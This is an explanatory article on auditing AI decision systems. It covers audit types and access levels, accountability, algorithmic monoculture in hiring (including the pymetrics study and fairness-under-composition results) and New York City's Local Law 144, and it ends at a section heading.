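# Verifying and auditing AI decisions across several operators and technologies

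## What an audit of an AI decision can establish

An AI audit examines an AI system, or an organisation that builds or runs one, against a stated standard. The auditor reports the result to someone entitled to judge it, such as a board, a regulator or the public. Banks, employers and hospitals use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people, and audits have become one of the main ways of checking those decisions. Most are single-operator audits, which look at one organisation's system, data and decisions. But somebody who needs a loan or a job deals with many organisations, whose systems may share a supplier, a dataset or an underlying model. Even if every one of those organisations passes its audit, that does not always mean the person got acceptable treatment overall.

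AI auditors took the practice from older fields. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors issue audited accounts to investors, and identifies safety inspection and social science as two other models. In one social science audit, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under black-sounding ones. Without seeing the employers' files, they found that white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback. Researchers now test AI systems from outside in much the same way, changing one detail of an input and checking whether the output changes.

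An audit usually involves several verifications, each establishing by evidence that a specific claim about a system is true, for instance that a lender's model approves men and women with the same repayment record at the same rate. The auditor also needs a standard that specifies which comparison to make and how large a difference to allow. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend, was about which standard to apply. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool raised more false alarms about Black defendants. Its developer answered that the scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the case to show that analysts with the same data can reach opposite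 verdicts when nobody has set the standard.

### Who takes part

When a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the company that built the model is the provider. The bank is the operator, because it runs the system and acts on its outputs. It is also a deployer, which here and in EU law means an operator whose system comes from someone else. The loan applicant is the affected person. A regulator enforces rules on the bank, the provider or both, and an auditor gathers evidence on whether they meet a standard.

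Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, sort audits by the auditor's relation to the company under examination. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier's product, or hires someone to do it, usually to check the terms of a contract. The bank might test the scoring model this way before paying for it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the provider and the operator, though in practice the company often chooses and pays the auditor, which can weaken that independence. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call any auditor with a contract with the company "internal", and reserve "external" for journalists, academics and campaigners without one. The same consultancy report can therefore count as third-party in one paper and internal in the other.

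### What the auditor gets to see

Auditors also differ in their access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. Grey-box access also shows part of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and lets the auditor retrain it to see what it could be made to do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, internal documents, earlier test results and details of how the operator uses the system.

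*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats outputs as the minimum for an informative audit, because they are concrete evidence about the particular system, but leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues think rigorous audits usually need more than outputs. An auditor cannot try every possible input and has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also cannot tell from outputs alone whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter applied afterward. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

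According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, third-party auditors grey-box access, and outside researchers black-box access. Each level describes how much an auditor can see of a single system. An auditor who has one bank's model weights, source code and meeting notes still cannot tell from them how another bank treated the same applicant.

### Three ways of conducting an audit

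*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, sets out the best-known procedure for a first-party audit. The procedure has five stages, which the paper illustrates with two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

In the scoping stage, the auditors set out what the product is for, whom it could hurt and which of the company's declared principles apply. In the mapping stage, they list the people and components involved and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists every foreseeable way a design could fail and ranks the failures by likelihood and severity. For the abuse tool, a false alarm may break up a family and a missed case may leave a child dead. The auditors then collect documents, including a "model card" on the model's intended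 uses and performance and a "datasheet" on where the data came from. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. In the testing stage, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth can probably launch after retraining on more varied faces, while the company may have to shelve the abuse tool. The paperwork forms an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which someone can later reconstruct the decisions.

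This procedure lets auditors see everything and start work before the product has hurt anyone. But Raji and colleagues admit that these auditors share an interest with the company they are auditing.

The procedure also assumes a company with its own product. Language models (AI systems that generate text) fit that assumption badly, because one company trains the model and many others build on it. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, answer with audits at three layers:

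- A **governance audit** examines the provider: its procedures, its incentives, who is responsible for what, and the record of how it developed the model. The auditor needs wide access to documents, premises and staff.
- A **model audit** examines the model after its initial training and before release. The auditor measures its performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, how easily an attacker could extract training data from it, and its truthfulness. One truthfulness test consists of 817 questions across 38 subject areas, though a good score is no guarantee in a specialised field.
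- An **application audit** examines a product built on the model. The auditor checks that its purpose is lawful and within the model's intended uses, and then studies its effects on users before and after launch. Outputs and public documents often suffice.

Audits at each layer supply evidence for the others. Suppose a model auditor finds that a model's summaries of long documents include figures that aren't in the documents. The auditor of a bank's loan-summary tool should then check that the bank designed the tool to guard against this error. Logs of the tool's mistakes should go back to the model's provider, and the governance auditor should check that the provider acts on them.

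This scheme follows a decision along its algorithmic supply chain, the linked organisations that contribute data, models, computing and software to it. But each application audit covers only one application, and nobody at any layer adds up the effects of all the applications that share a model. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for the companies that build on the models, but judged them hard to carry out because there are so many of these companies. They also concede that audits at all three layers miss some harms. They look to social and political reform, for example, if language models take work from translators and copywriters, which can happen even if the technology has no fault.

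A third approach audits an organisation's procedures rather than its technology. The drug company AstraZeneca published five ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020, and about a year later hired an outside firm to check its practice against them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. (AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate.) The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors read documents and questioned staff, first about company-wide structures and then about selected projects. They relied on the business to choose the projects because it had no inventory of its AI systems. They did not review code, datasets or model outputs in detail, and one employee asked what the audit had to do with AI.

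A process audit can support a claim such as "the company reviews its high-risk AI projects", but it provides much less evidence of how the systems affect people. Mökander and Floridi call process audits "fundamentally unable to produce verifiable claims" about the effects over time of systems that learn and change with their surroundings. AstraZeneca's auditors also lacked information held outside the company. The company's rules called for robust and inclusive training data, but for systems it had bought, neither the company nor the auditors had a full view of the vendor's training data. A participant in one audit meeting had asked an outside partner for the data but did not receive it.

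### Adequate decisions and acceptable effects

Whether a decision is adequate, meaning accurate, lawful and made in the proper way, is a separate question from whether the effects of all such decisions are acceptable. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from environmental studies, in which a power plant produces electricity reliably while polluting the air. An engineer can correctly certify the plant as reliable, and its neighbours can still have a valid complaint about the pollution.

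The questions differ more when several operators are involved. A system-level effect is a result for people, a market or a place that depends on the combined decisions of several operators. Whether audits of single operators can reveal such an effect depends on composition, meaning whether a property that holds for each part also holds for the parts combined.

In a hypothetical town, ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. The audit standard tolerates that rate, so all ten pass. Every applicant tries all ten lenders. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly refuse the same person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the lenders share one model and feed it the same information, they all make the same mistakes, and the chance is one in ten. The table also includes a case in between, where five lenders share a model and the other five err independently.

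| | Ten independent models | Five lenders share a model | All ten share a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals at each lender | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average wrongful refusals per applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Applicants with no wrongful refusal | 35% | 53% | 90% |
| Applicants whom all ten wrongly refuse | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |

An audit report from any one lender contains only the first row, which is the same in all three cases. Anyone with all ten reports can calculate the second row by adding up the error rates. They cannot calculate the last row, because it depends on *which* people each lender wrongly refuses. The ten reports together establish only a range. The share of applicants wrongly refused by every lender cannot exceed 10%, since those people must all be among the 10% whom the first lender wrongly refuses. It could be zero if each applicant is wrongly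 refused by exactly one lender.

The third row, however, favours the shared model, because far more people never experience an error. Someone who cared only about how many people are wrongly refused at least once would prefer it. But a borrower usually needs only one loan, and so can cope with one mistaken refusal but not with ten. Calculation can't settle which row matters, because that is a judgement about lending.

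Checking one lender is enough if that lender wrongly refuses nobody, because then no applicant can be wrongly refused by all ten lenders in the town. Otherwise, someone has to match the same applicants across lenders, or at least find out which lenders share models and data. This is multi-operator verification, which means checking a claim about the joint result of several organisations' systems with evidence from all of them. The example reflects a concern about algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. There is real-world evidence of repeated rejections from hiring software.

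Raji and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that decisions that are each correct in their own limited context can still cause trouble when they interact. Raji and colleagues were considering teams within one company, and they propose interviewing those teams. A lender's auditor has no comparable right to interview a competitor's staff.

### Who answers for the result

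An audit is supposed to help hold somebody to account, and much of this literature uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. As *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets it out, an actor has a duty to inform a forum about its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a bank and the forum a regulator, but a forum may also be a single person or the general public.

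On this account, an audit supplies information, and the rest of accountability depends on who receives it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum that receives it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) goes further, arguing that accountability means little if the people affected have no formal way to demand changes to a system.

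The ten lenders also complicate the other half of the definition, the actor. Each can give a full and honest account of its own refusals, but none of them refused anyone ten times. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find any one of them who is responsible for it. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022; "Who is to blame when algorithms err?") raises the same problem for automated decisions in organisations. The provider of a shared model seems a natural candidate because it contributed to every refusal, but it can reply that the lenders chose to rely on the model. *Computer Says No* (2021) takes up the idea of a "networked account", in which several actors each have a duty to explain their part. This gives the forum more explanations, but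 someone still has to put them together.

### The case against AI audits, and the reply

Even when an audit covers a single operator, critics complain, among other things, that the standards are vague or too easy to satisfy. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of combined AI systems, counts more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and most lacked an external, independent auditor. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), on software that interprets DNA evidence, describes how auditors can comply with a standard without delivering what its creators wanted. Companies can also exploit a narrow test. Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties group's test method.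 The test did not cover how the company had obtained its photographs of faces, which was the subject of the lawsuits.

Another complaint is conflict of interest, since an auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to go easy on it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds that basic protections, such as disclosing conflicts and rotating audit firms, are missing. It also notes that the EU's AI Act does not require independent external audits of all AI systems.

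An audit may also lead to very little change. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance, and its main example is a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors were independent enough to criticize the company harshly, and their final report in 2020 described some of its decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them, and nobody had the power to make the company adopt the rest.

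Defenders accept much of this and think it can be fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safeguards already standard in finance, such as public registers of conflicts, limits on selling other services to the same client, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and company. These would make each of the ten lenders' reports more believable but would not narrow the range between zero and 10%. Mökander and colleagues add that a limited instrument can still be useful alongside others. They give the example of commercial gender-classification software, which its providers quickly improved after an outside study found it less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

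It is uncertain how often audits work that well. Mökander complained in 2023 that claims about the limits of AI auditing rested on no more empirical research than claims about its benefits. A 2024 survey by Birhane and colleagues covered 341 academic audit studies and the work of regulators, journalists, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to results such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule, and that such results were fairly uncommon in AI.

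## One vendor's screening software at 156 employers

The hypothetical town with ten lenders has a real counterpart in hiring. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 156 employers screened job applicants with software from one vendor, pymetrics, which gave each applicant the same ID at every employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. It is the first study to track what hiring algorithms in actual use decided about the same applicants across employers.

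No employer could have supplied this data from its own files, and researchers who send out fictitious résumés see employers' replies but not the algorithms behind them. pymetrics provided the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential company information from the paper but not veto the findings.

### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. For each position, pymetrics had game results from at least 50 people who already did that job for the employer. It trained a model to tell those employees apart from random people in its database, and the model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.5 meant "recommend" and scores below 0.5 meant "do not recommend".

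On average, 41.8% of applications ended in "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues count this as a rejection, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly have read them all. That is plausible, but the researchers did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired, and some employers asked for more detailed ratings than yes or no.

The employers' decisions were partly linked. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored the results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against a person at every employer during that time. 42 models also served positions at more than one company. Anyone who applied to two positions that shared a model got the same score for both, though few applicants did this.

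### Pooled results, single positions and single people

The usual American test for unequal hiring outcomes is the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. It compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who get through. If s₁ is the rate for the group of concern and s₂ is the rate for the group that does best, the impact ratio is

r = s₁ / s₂

and a ratio below 0.8 counts as a large gap. The gap must also be bigger than chance would easily produce. With n₁ and n₂ applicants in the two groups, and p as the selection rate for both groups together, the test statistic is

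z = (s₂ − s₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

and it must reach 1.96. A position that meets both conditions shows "adverse impact". Suppose a model recommends 45 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants. The ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.12, so there is adverse impact. If it recommends 18 of 40 and 24 of 40, the ratio is still 0.75, but z is only 1.34 and the position passes. Adverse impact can trigger an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. A 2025 executive order has also put this whole theory of liability under federal scrutiny.

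Across all applications, pymetrics's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The paper's percentages imply about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from White applicants, which gives a z of about 41, so chance cannot explain the gap. But the ratio of the two rates is 0.90, which passes because the rule also requires a large gap. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published the same kind of pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

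Bommasani and colleagues object that the guidelines apply to one job at a time. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its pooled rates for men and women could still match. So they repeated the test for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and corrected for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact, compared with 136 before the correction. These positions drew many applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have passed the screening. A smaller share of positions, 5.3%, showed adverse impact on Asian applicants, but the shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications, because more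 Asian people applied. The true totals are probably higher, since most applicants did not state their race.

An employer could have found this alone, using a list of its own applicants for one job. The pooled analysis covered 156 employers but revealed less than a competent audit of a single operator would have. Pooling many operators' data is therefore no substitute for examining how their decisions combine, although New York City's guidance for its hiring-audit law appears to permit such pooling.

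Systemic rejection occurs when a person is rejected from every position they apply to. As with the ten lenders, neither pooled nor separate rates can reveal it. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The 4% figure is better known, but it describes only about 21 people, because just 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure describes roughly 3,600 people and is much more reliable. Neither figure includes the 84% of applicants who applied only once.

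| Unit examined | Result | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| All applications pooled | Black–White ratio of 0.90, which passes | The vendor |
| Each position | Adverse impact on Black applicants at 82 of 772 positions | The employer or the vendor |
| Each applicant, across the vendor's clients | No recommendation for 10% of people with four applications and 4% of people with ten | The vendor |
| Each applicant, across the whole labour market | Unknown | No single organisation |

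### How surprising is 4%?

If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be 0.418^10, or about 0.016%. The observed 4% is roughly 250 times as high.

This comparison is too crude, because rejection rates vary widely between positions. Suppose half of the people with ten applications chose positions with a 60% rejection rate, and the other half chose positions with a 23.6% rate. The average is still 41.8%, but the share of people with ten rejections rises to 0.30%, nearly 20 times the naive figure, even though no decision influences another.

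Bommasani and colleagues use a baseline that allows for this. For each person, they multiply together the actual rejection rates of the positions that person applied to. They then average the results over everyone with the same number of applications. (The full version, a Poisson-binomial distribution, also gives the expected share of people with one recommendation, two and so on.) In effect, they compare one applicant who tries employers X, Y and Z with three strangers who try one each. The observed rate of systemic rejection exceeded this baseline at every number of applications they examined.

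The baseline still ignores differences between applicants. Suppose a tenth of them are so badly suited to these jobs that each employer has a 90% chance of rejecting them, while everyone else faces a 36.4% chance. The average is again 41.8%. Even if employers judged independently and shared no software, 3.5% of people who applied ten times would then be rejected every time, which is close to what happened. The excess over the baseline therefore shows that the decisions were correlated, but not that the rejections were mistakes or that the shared vendor caused the correlation. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

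Bommasani and colleagues compare their result with data from the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Because the rate of systemic rejection in those data was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, Bommasani and colleagues infer that the excess in their own data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. But the economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so there was no badly suited tenth for employers to agree on rejecting. Real people who apply to employers with different vendors would make a fairer comparison, but Bommasani's team had no such data.

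Their simulation is more informative about what an applicant can do. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so the company could run its models on people who had never applied for the jobs in question. It scored 939 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them, though a recommendation only passes an applicant on to a recruiter. Real applicants apply for far fewer jobs, and not in every industry and city. The researchers therefore limited each person's options to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced, which left 145 on average, and drew from those at random. Systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, compared with 10 under the baseline.

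### Fair decisions that add up to an unfair result

Theorists had expected trouble of this kind, and some of it arises even when employers decide independently. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example with two groups. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance each time they apply. In group A, half the members are certain of acceptance and the other half have a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%, so the impact ratio is 1 and any employer with these rates passes an audit. If everyone applies to two employers, 6.25% of group B are rejected by both (0.25 × 0.25), compared with 12.5% of group A (half of 0.5 × 0.5). Group A's rate of total rejection is twice group B's, although each employer accepted the two groups at the same rate.

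The same can happen to individuals. Dwork and Ilvento start from a standard called individual fairness, under which two people's chances of acceptance may differ by no more than their qualifications do:

|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v)

Here pᵤ and pᵥ are the chances of person u and person v, and D is an agreed measure of how different their qualifications are. Suppose D is 0.1 and each employer has a 30% chance of accepting u and a 20% chance of accepting v. Each employer is fair, but after three applications u has a 65.7% chance of at least one acceptance and v has a 48.8% chance, a gap of 0.17. After ten applications the gap shrinks to 0.08. Dwork and Ilvento call the requirement that these combined chances differ by no more than D "OR fairness", because a person succeeds if one employer *or* another accepts them. They prove that for any non-trivial measure of qualifications, some set of fair classifiers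 violates OR fairness.

They also identify a case where separate checks are enough. If a set of employers is OR-fair and gives everyone at least an even chance of being accepted by at least one of them, the set stays OR-fair when another fair employer joins, provided that employer also gives everyone at least an even chance. This helps little here, because the people most at risk of systemic rejection have less than even odds.

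Operators with different purposes can also interfere with one another. An employer may try to show a job advertisement equally to qualified men and women, but sellers of household goods may outbid it for new mothers, so fewer women see the job advertisement. If the employer bids more for women in general, it reaches equal numbers of men and women, but the new mothers still see advertisements for household goods. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data on parental status that would reveal the problem. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing only a system's components cannot reliably show whether the whole system is fair.

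### What sharing an algorithm adds

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that employers themselves can be worse off when they share an algorithm. In their model, two employers, going in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each employer can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from a vendor. The recruiters make independent errors. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either recruiter's, but it is the same for both employers.

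Each of two employers may be better off using the vendor's software, whatever the other does. Yet the average quality of their hires can be lower when both use it than when neither does, because the second hire is worse. When both use the same ranking, the employer that hires second takes the runner-up from a list with the same errors. Its own recruiter would have given it a second opinion on the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two places to fill, which can do better by meeting again the next day and re-ranking the remaining candidates than by hiring its original second choice.

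They prove that, for recruiters of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, as long as two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. And the employer that hires second must benefit when the first employer uses a less accurate ranking. An auditor who tested the vendor's algorithm against each employer's recruiter would correctly report that the algorithm was more accurate.

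Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tested this outside hiring, with commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. For each of 11 datasets, they marked every error in a "failure matrix", with a row for each item and a column for each of three companies' systems. A row with three errors is a systemic failure. On one speech dataset, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of items wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of items, but they all failed on 12.9%. Because these items have correct answers, the shared failures are known to be mistakes, unlike the shared rejections in the pymetrics data.

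Progress by one company did little to fix the errors that all the systems shared. When a system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of its gains were on items that both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have fixed. An audit of that company alone would have recorded a better product. Human judgement may not solve this either. In a separate test on images of skin disease, two dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same images even more than the software did.

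In a newer experiment, *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models from ten providers choose between two invented candidates for a vacancy. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. They called a candidate systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that candidate less than half the time. The share of candidates systemically excluded rose from 5.6% with the raw models to 17.3% after post-training, the further training that makes a raw model useful as an assistant.

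Most of the increase seems to be good for employers, because the models had become better at matching candidates to the job and so agreed more often. But their biases against older applicants had also become more alike. The rate was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for those under 40. The candidates were short synthetic profiles and the models were fairly small, so the percentages may not carry over to real recruitment. Bone and colleagues want regulators to standardise bias audits so that someone can measure how far different firms' biases coincide, which no firm can do alone.

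### The same number of jobs

Manish Raghavan, who helped develop the two-employer model, has since criticized the case against monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a shared algorithm does not shut more people out of work, contrary to the most popular complaint about monoculture. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without work whether employers use one algorithm or 90.

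Each hire takes somebody out of the pool, so a person whom one employer rejects won't necessarily be rejected by all the rest, contrary to the complaint. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at the first employer is the top candidate at the second. Separate algorithms do get more people hired if every employer hires anybody who scores above a fixed threshold, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that this requires extra jobs.

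A candidate can be just as likely to end up without a job when employers use separate algorithms as when they share one. Hedden and Raghavan show this in the smallest case, with three candidates and two employers who hire one each. If nothing is known about the algorithms, a shared one can rank the candidates in six ways, and candidate C comes last and isn't hired in two of them, a chance of one in three. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and C ends up without a job in 12, which is also one in three.

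The same reasoning applies to social groups. Ninety separate algorithms can shut out a group even if they are not all biased against it, because people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. A candidate whom every employer ranks second gets no job if every employer has a different favourite. Whether a shared algorithm is riskier for a group than separate ones therefore depends on what one knows about the algorithms. If each puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out. If none does, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out, while separate algorithms could still shut one out by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when a single ranking determines the outcome.

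They consider two more versions of the complaint. The first is that a shared algorithm gives some people no chance at all, while a patchwork gives nearly everybody some chance. They reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that it is not obvious why fairness requires a lottery among candidates of unequal merit. The second is that a shared algorithm will reject the same people year after year. They answer with an example where this happens without a shared ranking. Employer 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and employer 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so A and C get the jobs. The next year both employers reverse their rankings, and B is out of work again. If the employers had shared a ranking, reversing it would have changed who missed out.

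Hedden and Raghavan concede more on accuracy. In their simulations, separate algorithms hired better candidates than a single algorithm of the same quality, and were better at finding good candidates who had looked weaker than they were on early evidence. A single algorithm that pooled all the separate algorithms' information hired even better candidates, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt anyone could build one in practice.

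The argument about numbers comes from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which models a market with many employers and applicants and a fixed number of places. In the model, a shared evaluation also affects who gets hired. When employers evaluate applicants separately and extreme errors are rare, they hire almost exclusively the best applicants as the number of employers grows, because an applicant needs only one high score and good applicants are much more likely to get one. A shared evaluation gives each applicant only one chance at a high score, so it leaves out more people whom fully informed employers would have hired. However, everyone hired under the shared evaluation gets their first choice of job, because an applicant who scores well with one employer scores well with all of them.

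The assumption that every job gets filled could also be wrong. If employers all compete for the same few candidates, some may hire nobody. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies this congestion and finds that results can improve drastically when employers anticipate one another's choices instead of just following the algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan mention congestion as a caveat. Finding out how much it matters in real labour markets would take empirical evidence, which none of these models provide.

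### What human consideration is worth

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, has done most to make systemic exclusion a moral issue. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a silly hiring criterion, such as purple shoelaces, does not wrong the people it excludes when only one employer uses it, but does when it governs a large part of a labour market and closes off a whole range of opportunities. They add that an algorithm can meet any one of the usual standards of fairness between groups, such as equal rates of false positives, and still misjudge the same individuals every time.

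In a later, unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel considers software that decides whose applications a human will read. On her account, a person has had a chance at a job only if a human considered the application. People whom every employer's software screens out could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people in that position, rather than just different people. She suggests that employers add some randomness to their screening. Creel takes no position on whether human consideration is good in itself, but in her argument it matters separately from who gets hired.

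Hedden and Raghavan respond that an applicant had a chance before the software scored the application, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can bring practice and confidence, but they see little benefit in being screened in for someone who gets neither an interview nor the job and never hears about it. They therefore set screening aside and analyse a market in which algorithms make all the hiring decisions, reasoning that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

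That last step is doubtful because their argument depends on a limit that applies to hiring but not to screening. A person can hold only one job, but any number of employers can shortlist them. Suppose 100 people apply to ten employers, each with one job and a shortlist of 58. If the employers share a ranking, the same 42 people miss every shortlist. If they rank independently, almost everybody makes at least one. Ten people get jobs in both cases. Hedden and Raghavan grant that a shared ranking would be more exclusionary for film awards, since one actor could win them all. One applicant can likewise receive recommendations from pymetrics for many jobs, so the fixed number of jobs does not undermine the finding that some people got no recommendations.

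It is harder to say whether those people lost anything of value. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and at a recommendation rate of 58%, about 1,400 applicants would remain. A recruiter cannot have given each of them much thought. If human consideration is valuable in itself, a pymetrics recommendation brought applicants very little of it, so Hedden and Raghavan's scepticism looks justified here. Their scepticism would be less justified for an employer that reads every application its software recommends.

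pymetrics's models used applicants' results from games, which the company kept for 330 days. An applicant who earned a qualification in that time would have carried the same results to the next employer. This is a different problem for them, because they dismiss the worry about repeated exclusion partly on the grounds that any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent job performance. Reusing the results doesn't reduce the number of jobs, but it could keep the same people ranked low for most of a year.

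To find out whether it did, someone would have to link the vendor's recommendations to employers' records of interviews and hires, and then to later employment, including at companies that never used pymetrics. US agencies cannot do this with the reports they already collect from large employers, which give only workforce totals. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, in which the same applicant already appears many times. They also ask legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right to access such data, because they expect their own findings to make other vendors less willing to volunteer it.

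## New York's audit law and the lawsuit against Workday

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, makes each employer check its own use of hiring software, even when many employers use the same provider. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, is instead trying to hold a provider responsible. He is suing Workday, whose recruiting software more than 11,000 organisations use, in federal court in California. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

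### What New York makes employers do

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) adds that the auditor must be independent and that candidates must get at least 10 business days' notice. All these duties fall on the deployer. A provider can commission an audit and share it with its customers, but each customer is still responsible for having a valid one.

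The city's 2023 rule on the law specifies the auditor's calculations. If a tool gives each applicant a yes or no, the auditor calculates the same impact ratios as in the four-fifths rule. If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as selected. The auditor compares the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women and White men.

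A ratio based on the median score can poorly reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.11.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though the employer may be breaking other laws. The auditor does not have to consider age or disability, or check whether high scorers turn out to be good at the job. An audit is valid for a year, during which the provider may change the model.

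The rule lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The exception for new users makes sense because they have no records to audit. A company that contributes 500 applications to a pool of a million, however, can publish a ratio that barely reflects its own hiring. Pooling can also hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did with pymetrics. The rule does not require the auditor to look for the same applicant in different employers' records, which is the one thing pooled data could add.

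### Who complies

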